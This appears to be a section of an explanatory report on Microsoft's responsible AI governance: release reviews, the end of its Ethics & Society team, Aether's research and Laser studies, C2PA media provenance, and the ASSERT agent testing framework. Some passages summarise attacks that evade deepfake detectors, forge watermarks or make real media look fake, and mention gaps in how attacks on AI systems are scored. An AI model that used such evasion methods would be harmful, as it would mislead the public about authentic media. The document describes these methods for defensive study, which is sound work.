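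Microsoft's IT department, which had more than 80 AI projects under way when the article about it appeared, is one example of how this works. One of its projects is an agent that takes reports of spills and broken lights in company buildings and opens repair tickets. Engineers register a system like this in an internal workflow tool while they are still designing it, entering a description, their division and the champion who should review the project. Their answers can trigger further requirements, for instance if they plan to release the system outside Microsoft.

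Before launch, the team completes a much longer release assessment covering the data, the possible harms and the planned safeguards. For sensitive uses and generative AI, experts from ORA, security, privacy and other teams join the review. The project can go live once it has met the requirements and passed the reviews.

Microsoft launched the tool in 2024 to put the Standard's requirements in one place, and its IT department helped develop it. The tool addresses a problem the pilot teams had complained about earlier, that the rules didn't fit their normal work. Managers in the department say the process saves time and gives engineers the confidence to experiment. They may be right, but they help run the process, and the article includes no engineer whose project it stopped or delayed.

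Like other specialists inside product teams, champions may find it hard to object to a colleague's project. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees another way to raise them if their managers don't listen.

### The end of the Ethics & Society team

The Ethics & Society team, whose last seven members lost their roles in March 2023, had also worked on applying rules to products. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. Former members told them that product teams often didn't know how ORA's principles applied to their work. The Ethics & Society team's job had been to show them how, and to write rules where none existed.

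Schiffer and Newton also described a recording of a 2022 meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the reorganization to the team. Montgomery said that Nadella and Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. This pressure is more worrying because Scott also co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI. One employee said the closure put both the business and the public at risk.

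Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles in product teams and in ORA, and praised the team's "trailblazing" work. Microsoft's figures support the first point, as it counted more than 400 people in its responsible AI community by the end of 2023, up from 350 in the middle of the year. Version 2, with its numbered requirements, should also have reduced the need for a team to translate the principles.

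But the timing supports the critics' view. Microsoft closed the team just as it was bringing generative AI to its customers, and it formalized requirements for that technology only in 2023. Product teams therefore lost a group that wrote rules for new situations before the Standard had been updated to address this one. A larger community of champions can apply existing rules more widely, but it doesn't necessarily replace people whose job was to notice missing rules.

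## What Aether contributes through research and advice

Since ORA took charge of the rules and the case reviews, Aether has had to work mainly by persuasion. Besides giving advice, its members produce research, guidelines and software that product teams are often free to adopt or ignore.

### The working groups

Much of this work happens in working groups, which the committee sets up for particular subjects. In its 2020 fact sheet, Microsoft listed six: sensitive uses, bias and fairness, the intelligibility of AI's reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practices. None of them covers privacy or security, probably because Microsoft already had company rules on both.

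Experts in each field co-chair the groups, according to Horvitz's *Aether Committee* page, which doesn't name the co-chairs. The groups investigate new problems, define good practice, build tools and advise individual teams. Microsoft says its researchers lead and take part in this work, so Aether partly serves to bring the company's scientists into contact with its products.

Around 2022, Microsoft reviewed a year's research and described 15 papers that Aether contributors had helped write. Many were collaborations with universities or other companies, so the papers show what Aether's contributors were studying rather than what the committee commissioned.

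Some of the results would be hard for a policy office to guess. In a large study of hiring decisions, people made significantly fewer gender-biased choices with recommendations from a deep neural network, whose workings they couldn't follow, than with recommendations from a simpler model that people consider easier to interpret. The researchers suggest that people rely more on their own judgment when they can't picture how a system reached its answer. If that is right, making a system easier to understand could sometimes make decisions worse, which matters to Microsoft because transparency is one of its principles.

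Another group built ToxiGen, a large set of machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. Moderation software often flags harmless text because it mentions a minority, and misses hateful text that contains no obvious slur. Engineers can use ToxiGen to train their filters on these less obvious cases. A survey in the same review found that AI practitioners often gave less weight to responsible AI values than the American public did, which is a concern for any company that relies on practitioners to apply its principles.

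### From research to a tool or a rule

The Aether Data Documentation Template began with the paper *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that the creators of a dataset write down why and how they made it. By 2020 Microsoft counted "Data Sheets" among the tools that Aether's working groups had helped put into use.

Researchers then studied how AI practitioners documented their data, and found the practice informal and inconsistent. Practitioners needed a form that fitted their existing work and made clear what a dataset meant for fairness, reliability, safety and privacy. The researchers revised the datasheet accordingly, and Microsoft published it as a template that anyone can use. A team choosing recordings for a speech recognizer, for example, could use it to check who the speakers were before training. Microsoft's review doesn't include the number of its teams that fill in the template,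 so there is much less evidence for its use than for the research behind it.

Microsoft's 2020 list of tools from Aether's working groups includes Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit; InterpretML, which helps explain a model's predictions; and Error Terrain Analysis, which, judging by its name, is probably the predecessor of the Error Analysis tool. Two years later, in version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, ORA recommended Fairlearn and Error Analysis for meeting one of its rules.

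Aether also recommended guidelines for human-AI interaction. Researchers later used them to try out a cheaper form of testing, in which they gave people short stories about an AI feature and asked for their reactions, so that a team could find a bad design before paying engineers to build it. A separate framework, HINT, is used to test features that change as they learn. The tests follow paid online participants over time, because a single session can't show how people adapt to a changing system.

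A finding becomes binding only when ORA puts it into policy. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, ORA decides which new policy or guidance to develop and then consults researchers, engineers, lawyers and other policy experts. Meanwhile, the responsible AI engineering team prepares tools and technical instructions. Microsoft shows the package to engineering teams before it takes effect.

Researchers therefore regularly help write the rules, but Microsoft doesn't reserve a place for Aether in this process. Aether's members may well be among the researchers ORA consults, but Aether's influence on the rules depends on whether ORA asks for their advice and accepts it.

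Aether may have kept a more direct role for a while. According to Microsoft's undated training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a responsible AI champion who finds no precedent for a difficult case presents it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. Microsoft started the champions program in 2020, after ORA had taken over the reviews, so the group apparently continued to hear some cases after the transfer. Horvitz's page, which puts the reviews under ORA, probably describes a later arrangement.

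### Laser studies

Aether organizes what Microsoft calls Laser studies of emerging technologies that could change a lot at once. In each study, experts from different parts of the company spend weeks to months analyzing one technology, then share their results with senior leadership. Horvitz writes that the experts look for immediate safeguards and also recommend longer-term research.

Two of these studies examined GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, before their release. According to Horvitz, the experts examined what the systems could do, identified worrying behavior, and gave the product teams guidance months before either system became generally available. Advice is much more useful at that stage than in the week before a launch, when most of the design is fixed.

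Horvitz calls the two studies influential, but he chairs the committee that organized them. He doesn't say on his page what the experts found or what the product teams changed, so readers can't judge from his account how much the studies mattered. The studies were also advisory, unlike the joint safety board's review of GPT-4.

Aether contributors also published research on AI code generators. They found that programming with these tools takes extra effort because people have to word their requests carefully and check the code for errors and security problems. Programmers still valued the suggestions because they were easy to edit. A test that only checks whether the code runs correctly would miss this benefit, since nearly correct code can save time. The researchers therefore proposed a measure that combines correctness with similarity to the code a programmer wants.

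Microsoft has published one complete study from its Laser program, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), which gives the program's full name as "Longer-term AI Safety in Engineering and Research". Its 12 authors worked for several months in 2025 on how to tell AI-generated images, audio and video from authentic recordings, with a team that covered AI, security, social science, policy and other fields. They thank Crampton, the head of ORA, for her feedback, but the acknowledgment doesn't show whether she turned any of the findings into policy.

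### Media provenance, from Aether to an industry standard

The 2025 study returned to a problem that Aether had worked on since 2019, when its Aether Media Provenance project looked for ways to certify where a piece of media came from and whether anyone had altered it. A visit by several team members to the BBC led to Project Origin, a collaboration between Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times. They focused first on news, and wanted viewers to be able to confirm that a video from a trusted broadcaster had arrived unchanged.

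Microsoft later co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops Content Credentials, an open standard for this purpose. According to Horvitz's page, the Aether project developed core methods behind the standard. Horvitz, Henrique Malvar and Paul England, three of the four people pictured on the BBC visit, also wrote the 2026 study.

The standard works in four steps:

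1. A camera, editing program or AI generator records how it made or changed a file.
2. It attaches this record, called a manifest, to the file.
3. It adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anybody alters the file or the manifest.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and shows who signed the file and what the signer said about it.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, because a signer can sign a false statement. The manifest is also easy to lose, because screenshots don't include it and some social media sites remove it from uploaded files.

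Young and colleagues therefore recommend combining the manifest with an invisible watermark, a slight change to the image or sound that carries an identification number. If the manifest disappears, software can read the number and retrieve a stored copy. Detection sometimes fails, and an attacker who works out the method can forge watermarks. Under defined conditions, though, a watermark and a securely signed manifest together allow what the researchers call high-confidence validation.

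The authors are less hopeful about the alternatives. Fingerprinting computes an identifier from a file and stores it in a database, where software can look for similar files. The authors consider fingerprinting useful for manual investigations but too unreliable and costly for routine checks. Detectors, which judge from the file alone whether AI made it, are vulnerable to deliberate attack. In earlier research, detectors often caught less than 70% of deepfakes under sophisticated attacks, and sometimes less than 30%. In Microsoft's own experiments, training a detector on such attacks cut their success rate from 41% to 2%. But attackers can learn new methods, so the authors would keep detectors as a last resort.

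The paper's most useful warning is about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can have an AI system generate a close imitation of it. A detector correctly labels the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker misleads the public by presenting that result as evidence against the original. The paper recommends that verification sites show where in an image an edit occurred and, by default, show the public only high-confidence results.

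### C2PA in 2026

By 2026 C2PA had grown far beyond the original project. According to Horvitz's undated page, it includes more than 100 companies and is part of a wider group of over 2,000 organizations, including camera makers, publishers and nonprofits.

C2PA has also tried to fix a weakness in how devices sign files. An ordinary camera that works offline can't protect its signing process well enough for high-confidence results, so an attacker might get it to sign false information. The lasting solution is a secure enclave, a protected area in the device's hardware. In the meantime, version 2.3 of the standard lets a signing certificate show the security level of the device or program. C2PA's Conformance Program enforces these levels and keeps a public list of products that meet the standard.

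Websites can now tell strong credentials from weak ones, but they still have to explain the difference to their users. Young and colleagues found that current displays are inconsistent and asked for research on what people understand from them. Language support is also incomplete. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says C2PA updated Content Credentials over the past year and committed to supporting more languages, with several Indian languages still to come.

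It is harder to tell how far Microsoft follows its own experts' advice. The Decoder noted in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that it was unclear whether the company would carry out the study's recommendations. Microsoft has since reported that it is pairing C2PA manifests with watermarks, one of the study's main recommendations. But it describes "readiness" to mark AI-generated content across its relevant products, which leaves unclear how many already do so. In July 2026 it also signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, so Microsoft now answers to regulators as well as its own scientists for some of this work.

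### Aether's current standing

The strongest dated evidence that Aether is still active is an endnote in Microsoft's 2025 report. It describes the committee and its working groups, in the present tense, as a source of expertise on new trends. Horvitz's undated Microsoft profile also says he "founded and chairs" the committee.

There is less evidence from 2026. In that year's report, Microsoft doesn't name Aether when it describes its governance community or the work on the new Standard. Microsoft's current web page, *Principles and approach*, doesn't mention Aether either, but it also leaves out ORA and the Council, which clearly still exist, so that omission means little.

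The published Laser study is a better but ambiguous clue. Horvitz writes on his page that Aether organizes and leads these studies, while Young and colleagues write that the Office of the Chief Scientific Officer leads them. Horvitz is both the chief scientific officer and Aether's chair. The two accounts also differ on the early provenance work, which Horvitz attributes to an Aether project and Young and colleagues attribute to a Microsoft Research team under him. Microsoft may have moved the program out of Aether, or the same people may be working under another name. Either way, the kind of research that Aether used to organize continued through 2025.

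None of these accounts shows who Aether's current members are or how often they meet. The committee probably still exists, with a lower public profile than it had in 2020.

More groups at Microsoft also now do work similar to Aether's. ORA's Emerging Technologies program has much the same purpose as a Laser study. Microsoft Research has a Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which uses social science methods to check whether AI tests measure what they are supposed to measure. The center found serious gaps in common ways of scoring attacks on AI systems and in using one AI system to grade another.

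In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, a free testing framework that builds on the center's work. A developer writes a rule for an AI agent in ordinary language, such as "ask before deleting a file." ASSERT breaks the rule into specific behaviors, generates test cases, runs them on the agent and scores the results. Some of the center's researchers may also belong to Aether, but Microsoft credits the center.
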